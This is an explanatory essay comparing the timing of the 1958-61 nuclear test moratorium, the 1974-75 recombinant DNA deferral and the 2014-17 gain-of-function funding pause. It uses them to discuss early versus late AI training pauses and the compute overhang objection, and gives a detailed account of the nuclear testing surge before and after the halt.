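# The timing of three research moratoria (nuclear testing, recombinant DNA, gain-of-function) and what it suggests for AI pauses

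## Why does it matter whether an AI pause comes early or late?

A moratorium is a halt to a defined activity that the people declaring it describe as temporary. It differs from a ban in that someone expects the work to start again. Scientists and governments have declared moratoria when they thought a line of research might do serious harm and wanted time to find out, or time to build protections. Some people now propose the same for artificial intelligence: for a period, companies would stop training models more capable than the ones they already have. (Training is the computation that produces a model. The amount of computation that goes into training or running an AI system is its compute.)

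Supporters of a pause disagree about when it should begin, and one of the main objections to pausing at all concerns what builds up while work is stopped. Three earlier halts offer some evidence on both points. Between 1958 and 1961 the nuclear powers suspended nuclear test explosions. In 1974 and 1975 biologists put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. From 2014 to 2017 the United States government withheld funding from some gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals.

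The three halts took different forms, and who can break a halt depends largely on its form. The biologists' halt was voluntary. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The request had no legal force, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A funding halt has more force but binds only the laboratories that take the funder's money. The nuclear halt rested on parallel declarations by rival states, each of which promised to stop for as long as the other did. President Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, repeated his August offer to withhold American tests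 for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Either side could end such an arrangement in a day. A pause among AI companies would most resemble the biologists' halt, while one between the United States and China would most resemble the nuclear halt.

Someone also has to decide when a moratorium ends. An exit condition states what must be true, or what people must have built, before they lift it. Eisenhower's offer set a time period but no exit condition. Berg and colleagues set one, saying the experiments should wait until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or "until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

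### What builds up during a pause

According to the overhang objection, pausing AI is risky because chips and methods keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ends. The overhang is the gap that builds up between what people are doing and what the available inputs would allow.

As a simplified example, suppose that usable training compute, the most a leading company could put into a single training run, doubles every year, and that the last run before a pause uses 1 unit. Without a pause, the company trains with 2 units after one year and 4 after two. If training stops for two years while chip factories and data center builders carry on, usable compute still rises to 4 units, so the first run after the pause can use four times as much compute as the last run before it. In general, if usable compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the pause lasts *T* years,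 the first run can use *g* to the power *T* times as much. The company reaches the same level on the same date as it would have without a pause, but it does so in one step, so nobody has spent a year with the model trained on 2 units.

| Largest training run | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two-year pause, sudden end | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
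| Same pause, but usable compute grows only 25 percent a year while it lasts | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Same pause, then a ceiling that doubles every six months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Besides this arithmetic, the objection depends on two premises: that companies can quickly turn the stored-up compute into capability, and that a quick rise is worse than a gradual one. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a survey of past technologies, gives the usual reasons for the second premise. After a jump, safety researchers have had less time to work with the most advanced models, and society has had less time to get used to each level of capability before the next arrives.

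The first premise is harder to settle. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simplified pictures. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that stops for two years returns to that curve when it restarts. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate and the two years are lost. Only the first produces catch-up, meaning that progress is faster after the pause than before it and recovers some or all of what was lost. The truth probably lies between the two, partly because companies learn by doing. A training run of 10^28 operations goes better for a team that did one of 10^27 the year before, and a team coming out of a long pause would lack that experience.

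Annual doubling is a simplification, and the real rate depends heavily on which input is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would give a factor of 25 over two years. But most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which together account for roughly the whole fivefold increase. If companies spent no more on a run after a two-year pause than before it, better chips alone would give them a factor of about 2.2. It is also unclear how much compute should count as usable. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute, so a well-funded company might rent or buy more than its own data centers could supply.

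Spending might also fall. AI Impacts observes that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for the specialized chips known as TPUs, so a halt in AI development should slow chip development too. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* extends the point to chip production, supporting infrastructure and the number of people entering the field. In the toy calculation, if usable compute grows by 25 percent a year during the pause instead of doubling, the first run afterward is about 1.6 times the old size rather than 4 times. The company then stays some sixteen months behind the path it would have followed without a pause, because the part of a pause that does not become overhang becomes lasting delay. How far investment would drop is uncertain, since companies also use their chips to serve customers, and a halt confined to training would leave that demand in place.

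Suppose regulators end the pause in stages, first holding runs at the old size and then letting the ceiling double every six months. The company still reaches 16 in year 4, so the pause has caused no delay by that date. But it gets there in four doublings rather than a single leap, with a model to examine after each one. Progress during those two years is still catch-up, at twice the ordinary pace. If the ceiling doubled once a year instead, the company would never recover the lost ground. The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends all at once, whether because the policy expires, a court strikes it down or a government becomes alarmed by a rival's progress.

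In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and a catastrophe has a 75 percent chance of happening if nobody slows down. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and has not been measured. Each month spent at a given level of capability adds risk, as does each step up to a higher level. A pause adds months at whatever level the frontier has reached, but compute accumulates in the meantime, so the laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it otherwise would.

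Gan calculates the effect of a pause during which nobody learns anything about safety. A twelve-month pause at the very start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because waiting with the early model is fairly harmless. A pause starting in month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged, and later ones raise it. Under Gan's equations, the earliest pause also delays the final milestone by only about five months, because catch-up recovers the rest, whereas the same pause starting in month 12.8 delays it by nearly ten.

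In this model, catch-up makes the world safer, the opposite of what the overhang objection predicts. This result depends on one assumption, which Gan makes explicit: a given increase in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, the overhang objection becomes a concern again. A pause that lets researchers learn something could also be worthwhile at times when an idle pause would not be.

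Growing compute also makes a pause harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have agreed to stop, one of them six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. After two years, it would need less than six months, because it would have much more compute for the same research. Each side would then have less time to notice cheating and respond.

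### Early or late relative to what?

An early pause begins before the feared capability exists or can do harm. Its supporters argue that nobody can halt an industry on the day a halt becomes necessary, because arranging one takes time and the danger of a new model is hard to judge. They add that a first pause would establish institutions and procedures for later ones and show that pausing is possible.

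A late pause begins when the dangerous capability exists or soon will. Its supporters argue that safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, so a month of pause is more useful at that stage. They also think the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, and that an early pause that seems pointless in hindsight would make the next one harder to get.

Both camps time the pause relative to "the danger", which can mean at least four moments: when the technique becomes possible, when an accident first becomes possible because someone has made the hazardous thing, when the first real harm occurs, or when safeguards are ready. A pause can come after the first three and still be long before the fourth.

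Whether the recombinant DNA moratorium came early or late depends on what it is measured against. By the summer of 1973, according to the National Library of Medicine, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, on a plasmid (a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside the cell). The call for a moratorium followed a year later, which was late relative to the technique but early relative to harm, since Berg and colleagues wrote that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also came before anyone had agreed on the containment such work would need, meaning the laboratory barriers and weakened host organisms that keep an escape from doing damage. People who want an early AI pause and people who want a late one can therefore both cite this case.

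Five dates keep these meanings apart:

1. when the feared act became possible
2. when the pause began
3. when it formally ended
4. when barred work first resumed
5. when activity regained its earlier rate

A moratorium can formally end long before the paused work resumes. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would lapse on December 31, 1959, and that the country considered itself free to test again. It did not do so until September 1961. Because no American tests immediately followed the formal end, anyone who looked only at that date might conclude that the pause had created no pressure to resume testing.

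The gap between the fourth and fifth dates matters for a different reason. Most halts leave a backlog of specific work that was ready or planned when the pause began. A burst of activity in the first months after a restart may only be researchers clearing that backlog, and it can fade once they finish. Catch-up in the sense of the overhang objection is a larger claim, that the field moves faster than it did before the halt and makes up the ground it lost. Telling the two apart requires following the activity past its first results and comparing it with the rate before the halt.

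| Case | Halt | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | November 1958 to September 1961 | Test explosions by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Two types of experiment: giving bacteria new plasmids for toxins or certain antibiotic resistances, and joining animal virus DNA to DNA that copies itself |
| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | US government funding for some experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals |

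The nuclear dates follow the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* and slightly simplify what happened. On November 7, 1958, a week after the talks opened, Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing. The recombinant DNA halt also has no clear end date. Scientists agreed at a February 1975 conference that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines, but the National Institutes of Health did not issue its guidelines until July 1976.

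In 1974, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to halt only the two types of recombinant DNA experiment in the table. For a further group, experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. Retellings most often get this scope wrong. AI Impacts, for instance, describes the halt as a temporary ban on all experiments involving recombinant DNA. The scope matters because a field that sets aside only its riskiest experiments will restart differently from one that stops completely, since much of its work continues and its methods keep improving.

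## Why did the nuclear powers stop testing in 1958, and what did they do during the halt?

Fallout turned nuclear testing into a public controversy. On February 28, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons but got 15, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a set of declassified records with commentary, cites a military analysis from that May. The analysis found that the bomb had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one member's death.

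Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom exploded 231 devices in the atmosphere, while protest grew around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. In 2001 American government researchers tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

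Eisenhower considered a moratorium as early as May 1954, largely to protect the country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (Eisenhower, 1957) offered to stop testing for up to two years, but only as part of a wider disarmament agreement.

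Early in 1958, Eisenhower's scientific advisers gave him reason to think that a halt would do the United States little harm. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March that the country would probably lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. The group also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights would make cheating very risky, except with small explosions. Within days, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its tests. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series "of unprecedented intensity" and had reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with its own announced tests.

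He was right about the announcement's conditions, but it still put Washington under pressure. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked his disarmament advisers that April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower proposed that technicians from both sides work out how to police a ban. They met in Geneva that summer and, according to Burr and Montford, concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

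On August 22, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for one year starting October 31, when talks would also begin. Two days earlier, he had told Strauss that the Commission's position would lead only to an endless arms race.

### The rush to test before October 31

The offer gave both sides ten weeks' notice, and both used the time to test. American testers had been hurrying since the spring. In *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a government-commissioned history, Ogle (1985), one of the leaders of the American test program, writes that the prospect of a halt enlarged the 1958 program. The planners of Hardtack, the Pacific series that began in April, had intended 24 or 25 explosions and ended up with 35. In June, Willard Libby, an Atomic Energy commissioner, argued that since this series might be the last, the laboratories should carry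 out every test they thought important, whatever the total.

On the day of Eisenhower's offer, General Dodd Starbird, who ran the Commission's weapons division, asked the two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, what they could fire in Nevada before the deadline. He told them to postpone research, development and production where necessary. The earlier plan had been for eleven tests, seven of them safety experiments, which check that a weapons accident would not set off a nuclear explosion. Officials announced about ten low-yield explosions, but the crews carried out 37 tests in seven weeks, using tunnels, towers and balloons. The laboratories sometimes traded firing sites to save time. On the last night, a device called Adams hung from its balloon past midnight while the crew waited for the weather to clear. Starbird cancelled the test because diplomats were due to meet in Geneva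 a few hours later.

| American series in 1958 | Dates | Place | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Project 58A | February to March | Nevada | 2 |
| Hardtack, first phase | April 28 to August 18 | Pacific | 35 |
| Argus | August 27 to September 6 | South Atlantic | 3 |
| Hardtack, second phase | September 12 to October 30 | Nevada | 37 |

These add up to 77, which matches the official count for the year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 18 U.S. tests in 1955, 18 in 1956 and 32 in 1957, so the country tested more in 1958 than in the three previous years combined. The 77 tests average 21 a year from January 1958 to the end of August 1961, a period that includes both the rush and the halt, compared with about 23 a year from 1955 to 1957.

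By that measure, the halt hardly reduced American testing, because the United States had moved so many tests up into 1958. The measure is only a rough guide, since many of the autumn explosions were small and much of the Pacific series would have taken place anyway. Still, the halt inflated the 1958 total, so comparing the years after the halt with 1958 alone would be misleading.

The Soviet side of the rush is less well documented. The Soviet Union had paused testing in March and resumed in late September with two very large explosions. Eisenhower described intensive testing in the Arctic until the end of October, followed by more at another site, but did not say how many tests there were. The last Soviet explosion before the halt took place on November 3. Britain also carried out some final tests that autumn.

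Haste compromised two high-altitude explosions in August that were meant to show how such bursts affect missiles and communications. Both went off in the wrong positions, and clouds hid them from most of the cameras. Los Alamos scientists asked to repeat one, but Starbird refused. In late October, Starbird asked for plans to keep testing past the deadline in case the Soviet Union did, and the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, nearly rebelled. Bradbury thought it was time to stop for a while and take stock, whatever the politics. Ogle recalls that most of the testers were exhausted and glad of the break.

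### A halt with no treaty behind it

Khrushchev had accepted Eisenhower's date for the talks but not his moratorium. The halt therefore began as an American and British suspension, which the Soviet Union joined a few days late by ceasing to test. No inspectors monitored the halt, which the U.S. Department of Energy still calls a "unilateral testing moratorium".

The United States chose a one-year suspension partly for appearances. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records an objection, raised in a White House discussion, that with a nine-month suspension the United States would seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) proposed that, under a treaty, the suspension continue from year to year as long as the inspection system was working and the parties were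 making progress on wider arms control. The treaty that was to contain these conditions was never concluded, so they never took effect.

The terms of the halt loosened over time. Eisenhower said the Soviet tests of early November released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the suspension "for the time being". In August 1959, according to Time, he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and extended it by two months, to the end of the year. When he let it lapse that December, he promised only that the country would announce any resumption in advance. A few days later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the Western nations did. The halt rested on these two promises for the last 20 of its 34 months.

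In February 1960 France exploded its first nuclear device, in the Sahara. France was a Western nation, so its test met Khrushchev's condition on a literal reading, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing for another eighteen months.

The Geneva talks were supposed to replace these declarations with a treaty, but they stalled over inspections. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor. Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over such visits and later offered three a year, while the United States and Britain wanted 20. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

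The autumn rush of tests had made agreement harder. After studying seismic records of the underground explosions in Nevada, American analysts decided that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling small explosions from earthquakes. In January 1959 the United States announced that the proposed network could identify explosions only down to a size nearer 20 kilotons than five. Soviet delegates refused to reopen the question, and Dulles himself expected them to see the American move as a breach of faith. Burr and Montford explain that the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and that their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

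A second technical argument did as much damage to the test-ban talks. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a country could muffle an underground explosion by a factor of about 300 by setting it off in a very large cavity. Some of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone could dig such a hole. But the theory stood up to scrutiny, and after a briefing in July 1959 Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". By the spring of 1960 the two sides had come close to a partial ban that left out small underground explosions. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, and the summit that was to settle the remaining points collapsed.

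### Late for fallout, earlier for missile warheads

The halt came years after fallout had begun to cause harm. Ogle thinks that nobody involved in the decision, including the president, saw worldwide fallout from future tests as a serious hazard, and that they were responding to the public's fear of it. If the 2001 estimate of deaths is even roughly right, the public judged the hazard better than the officials did. A late halt could still do some good, because every atmospheric test adds more fallout.

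The halt also came too late to prevent the development of the hydrogen bomb. The Bravo test had shown in 1954 how powerful such a weapon could be, and in November 1958 Bethe told the State Department that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield".

Warheads for long-range missiles were at an earlier stage. Missiles can carry only limited weight, so designers wanted more explosive power from smaller, lighter devices. Bethe's group had reported in March 1958 that this was where American weapons still had room to improve. At a meeting in May 1959, weapon designers and military officials listed the Minuteman, Atlas, Titan and Pershing missiles among the programs that would benefit from tests. They also warned that without testing they might have to offer warheads with less certain performance.

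The halt prevented the testing of one new warhead for intercontinental missiles, the W38, but not its deployment. In August 1958 Los Alamos, which had just been assigned the warhead, proposed to test it in the Pacific by October 10. Eisenhower refused to allow any more Pacific explosions. Livermore then took over the work, and the W38 entered the American stockpile in 1961–62 and left it in 1965 without ever being tested.

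Of the dangers involved, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries was at the earliest stage when the halt began, because only three countries had tested. State Department analysts suspected in March 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to stop a fourth, since a country could hardly develop a weapon without testing it. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also worried about the spread of weapons, and in March 1959 he argued against allowing even underground tests because new countries could use the exception to develop them.

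The halt covered only the three states that already had the bomb. France had made no promise to join, and in July 1959, during the halt, it announced that it would test. China's leaders had decided in the mid-1950s to build a weapon. Even a halt that comes early relative to a danger can leave out the people who pose it. The three powers hoped that a treaty would eventually put pressure on other states.

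### Work that continued

The moratorium stopped only nuclear explosions. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States would continue weapon research, development and "laboratory-type experimentation". Los Alamos and Livermore still had a great deal of data from 1958 to analyze, and Los Alamos also had samples from older and foreign tests. Progress was uneven, partly because neither laboratory had enough computing power to make full use of the results. Design work also continued, and at a meeting in May 1959 Livermore introduced the idea of warheads that would do their damage mainly through radiation, which newspapers later called the neutron bomb.

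The two laboratories responded differently to the halt. Edward Teller, Livermore's director, wanted to keep exploding devices under any label that diplomacy would allow. Bradbury and many of his colleagues at Los Alamos thought a ban might be good for the country. He saw no point in being ready to test at short notice, because a few months' delay mattered little when "it takes four years to get from test to stockpile."

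They also disagreed about what counted as a test. A week after Eisenhower's offer, Teller wrote to Starbird that explosions too small for others to detect should be legal, and suggested allowing anything up to at least 100 tons of TNT. Starbird thought that politically impossible, but hoped to win permission in Geneva for safety experiments of up to 10 tons. Bradbury objected that a safety experiment with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium, and that nobody could distinguish it from other kinds of test by its measurements. He added that Los Alamos would pursue weapons development by every means short of a nuclear explosion. During the halt, Los Alamos carried out some very small experiments, which the government treated as laboratory work rather than weapon tests.

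Teller had more hope for Plowshare, a program to use nuclear explosions for digging harbors, freeing oil and producing power. The program received funding, an advisory committee and a site in New Mexico. But it carried out no nuclear explosions until December 1961, after the halt had ended, because neither side could be sure that the other's peaceful explosions were not disguised weapon tests.

Detection research took up much of the remaining effort. Between December 1959 and March 1960, an American team set off conventional explosives in salt, some in hollow cavities and some packed tightly, and compared the tremors. Latter's theory was approximately correct for conventional explosives, but experts disagreed about whether that settled the question for nuclear ones. By the end of 1959, the government had moved a sizable part of the year's weapons money into preparing underground explosions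 for this kind of research. It had not yet approved the explosions, but digging tunnels and building instruments kept test crews employed.

### How ready each side was to resume

Eisenhower wanted the United States to be able to test again if the Soviet Union broke the halt. In October 1958 General Alvin Luedecke, who commanded the Pacific test force, proposed keeping the capacity to fire three or four devices within three months and ten or twelve more within nine. Contractors also planned on nine months to resume full-scale testing in the Pacific.

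The US capacity to test began to decline almost at once. Two weeks into the halt, a Commission manager warned that cutbacks in Nevada had endangered the site's 90-day readiness. By April 1959 officials across the government assumed that any future tests would take place underground or in space, and saw little reason to pay for anything else. The Army had about 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the Pacific proving ground, at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later. In August 1959 the military command disbanded the group that had run the technical side of Pacific testing for more than a decade, which Ogle considers possibly the most damaging single step. The Air Force's special weapons center shrank from roughly 1,000 people in 1958 to 14 in 1961.

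Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had been pressing Eisenhower to resume testing, but he ordered his department to stop all test preparations as of January 1, 1960, the day the United States became free to test. In July 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee called preparations for a resumption "seriously inadequate".

Ogle wrote for people who might have to restart a test program, so he had a reason to emphasize the loss of readiness. The personnel figures support his account for the Pacific. Readiness for underground testing declined less, because Plowshare and the detection program needed many of the same skills. The United States carried out an underground explosion two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

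Soviet preparation is much harder to reconstruct. John S. Foster Jr., a former director of Livermore, writes in the foreword to Ogle's history that the Soviet series of autumn 1961 "gave every evidence of careful and deliberate preparation". He infers this from the size and speed of the series and does not say when the preparation began. President Kennedy also said that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were negotiating. In April 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles could not tell Kennedy whether the Soviet Union was cheating, and said that detecting a small explosion would be a matter of luck. A scientific panel that summer could not settle the question either.

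American experience gives only a rough estimate of when Soviet preparations began. If Soviet crews needed the nine months that American planners allowed for a full series, they must have started around December 1960. But the United States had begun a 37-shot series in Nevada three weeks after Eisenhower's offer, with working crews and a smaller program already planned. If the Soviet test organization had also stayed intact, it might have needed only a few months, or less.

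"Preparing" could also mean designing weapons, keeping the test sites staffed, or ordering a particular series of tests. Soviet designers presumably kept working on new weapons throughout the halt, as American designers did, and that broke no promise. Keeping crews at the test sites would have been prudent, and American generals were asking to do the same. Ordering a particular series for a particular month meant planning to end the halt, and only Soviet orders to the laboratories and test sites could date that decision. The date matters for judging the moratorium. If Moscow ordered the series in late 1960, it was planning to end the halt before Kennedy took office. If it ordered the series in the summer of 1961, the crisis over West Berlin becomes a much more likely cause.

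## Did the end of the test moratorium release a surge of testing?

On July 10, 1961, Nikita Khrushchev summoned his nuclear weapons designers to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein 2021) reconstructs the meeting from participants' memoirs. The meeting is the best available evidence of when Moscow decided to end the moratorium. It suggests the summer of 1961 rather than the previous winter, although Khrushchev may have decided before he told the scientists.

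The timing had a lot to do with West Berlin, which American, British and French forces held although it lay deep inside East Germany. On June 21 Khrushchev threatened to make a separate peace with the East Germans before the end of 1961, which would have put Western access to the city in doubt. He also said that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did, but less than three weeks later he was planning to test first.

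Wellerstein thinks the Berlin crisis was the main cause of Khrushchev's decision to resume testing. Khrushchev also judged the new president, John F. Kennedy, to be weak, and the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. In his memoirs, Khrushchev instead blamed the scientists and generals who had pressed him to test, and Burr and Montford also report pressure from the Soviet military. The two accounts are compatible, since the generals may have wanted for years to test, and Berlin gave Khrushchev a reason to let them.

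East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on August 13. On August 30 the Soviet Union announced that it was abandoning the moratorium, claiming that the Americans were about to start testing underground. In the same statement, it boasted of designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons. The first Soviet explosion came on September 1.

Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5. The Atomic Energy Commission had only small devices ready, and White House officials worried that these would look feeble beside the Soviet explosions. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, persuaded Kennedy not to rush into testing something larger. The first American test took place in Nevada on September 15, and the White House later presented the small underground series as an advantage by contrasting it with the fallout from the Soviet tests.

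Kennedy took longer to approve tests in the atmosphere. Time reported early in 1962 that he did not want to announce them until the test facilities were ready, because an early announcement would only prolong the protests. He also needed a new site, because the old Pacific ones, Eniwetok and Bikini, were small and too close to inhabited islands. The British let the Americans use Christmas Island, and testing began there on April 25, 1962. By early November, the United States had set off 36 explosions in the Pacific: 24 at Christmas Island, 10 around Johnston Island and two elsewhere.

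### How quickly each side returned to full-scale testing

Both countries carried out more tests in 1962 than in any year before the halt.

| Year | American tests | American yield (megatons) | Soviet tests | Soviet yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1956 | 18 | 20.8 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 1957 | 32 | 0.3 | 16 | 6.2 |
| 1958 | 77 | 35.6 | 34 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
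| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 0.06 | 59 | 86.4 |
| 1962 | 96 | 24.1 | 79 | 133.8 |
| 1963 | 43 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 1.1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The American counts come from the U.S. Department of Energy and match the figures usually quoted for 1958 to 1962. They leave out joint tests with Britain (two in 1962, four in 1963 and two in 1964). The Arms Control Association, the source of the Soviet counts, lists 47 American tests for 1963 because it includes the four joint tests.

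The Soviet yields come from Norris and Cochran's compilation *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, which draws on the official Russian list. The American yields are rougher because the government published only a range for many tests, such as "less than 20 kilotons", and Norris and Cochran's 1994 study of American testing assigned each range an average value. The resulting American total for 1962 may be much too low, since Wellerstein puts the Pacific series alone at about 40 megatons.

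The Soviet Union returned to full-scale testing almost at once. It carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, compared with 34 in all of 1958. By mid-October, yields had ranged from less than a kiloton to 12.5 megatons. From September 1961 to the end of 1962, the Soviet Union averaged about a hundred tests a year, three times its 1958 total.

The surge looks even larger when measured by yield. According to Norris and Cochran, the tests of 1961 and 1962 released 77 percent of all the energy from Soviet nuclear explosions between 1949 and 1990. But the five largest bombs released about 127 of the two years' 220 megatons, so the number of tests better indicates how busy the laboratories and test crews were.

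The American return is harder to date. The United States conducted ten tests in the fifteen weeks after September 15, 1961, a rate of about 34 a year, compared with an average of 23 a year from 1955 to 1957. By number of tests, it regained its earlier rate immediately. But those ten explosions released only about 0.06 megatons in total, while the Soviet tests that autumn released about 1,500 times as much. The United States did not resume large explosions, or any in the atmosphere, until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

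Preparation explains much of that gap. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that during the halt the Soviet Union created an extensive new test area for explosions of around 100 megatons at Sukhoy Nos, a cape on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. The area had a target field tens of kilometers across, a port with its own power station, and a command post about 90 kilometers from the field's center. Workers could hardly have built all this in the seven weeks between the Kremlin meeting and the first explosion. The Soviet Navy had also held maneuvers on the islands every autumn since 1957, mostly with conventional explosives, which would have kept some of the people and equipment ready.

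These preparations explain how the Soviet Union could begin a full series less than two months after Khrushchev told his designers about it. The United States had let its Pacific organization shrink and had kept up mainly its underground skills, so in September 1961 it could conduct only small underground tests. The Soviet preparations don't prove that Moscow had been planning to break the moratorium, since a cautious government would have wanted a test site ready anyway.

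The Americans needed less than the full eight months for technical preparation, though. Kennedy's government spent much of that time arguing about whether to test in the atmosphere at all, and negotiating for an island. Still, American contractors had estimated during the moratorium that returning to full-scale Pacific testing would take nine months, which is close to the actual delay.

Until 1958 the United States tested in separate series with months between them. From September 15, 1961, it tested all year round, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and this change lasted well beyond the surge. The number of American tests fell by more than half after the 1962 peak, but the totals of 43 in 1963 and 45 in 1964 were still nearly twice the annual average for 1955 to 1957.

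### The fifty-megaton bomb

On October 30, 1961, a Soviet bomber dropped the most powerful weapon ever exploded. It went off about four kilometers above Novaya Zemlya and destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometers away. The bomb, later known as the Tsar Bomba, had a yield of 50 megatons according to Wellerstein and official Russian publications, but Khalturin and colleagues consider an earlier Russian figure of 58 megatons more reliable.

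Its designers had sixteen weeks from the Kremlin meeting, but they had earlier work to build on. In 1956 Soviet engineers had prepared a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons for testing. Officials postponed the test because scientists could not predict how far the blast and fallout would reach, and in March 1957 the government put the bomb into storage. The government later had the parts recycled, except for the huge casing, which had been extraordinarily hard to make. The front section alone was welded together from 1,520 pieces.

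The warhead also drew on earlier work. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a second stage containing fusion fuel. Two physicists, Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev, had found a more efficient way to transfer energy between the stages, and a test in February 1958 showed that it worked. In May 1960, during the halt, foreign newspapers speculated about gigantic bombs. One of the designers later recalled that Sakharov and others considered whether such a bomb was plausible and came up with the scheme they eventually used.

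When Khrushchev asked for proposals in July 1961, someone suggested a 100-megaton bomb, and he seized on the idea. The scientists had apparently intended a smaller experiment until they found the old casing. They still had to design a warhead for a yield nobody had tried, manufacture it and work out how to test it safely. Near the end, a colleague of Sakharov's decided that the design would fail, and Sakharov changed it only days before the explosion. By comparison, Seaborg told Kennedy that October that the United States would need six months to a year to add a 100-megaton bomb to its stockpile, even at the highest priority.

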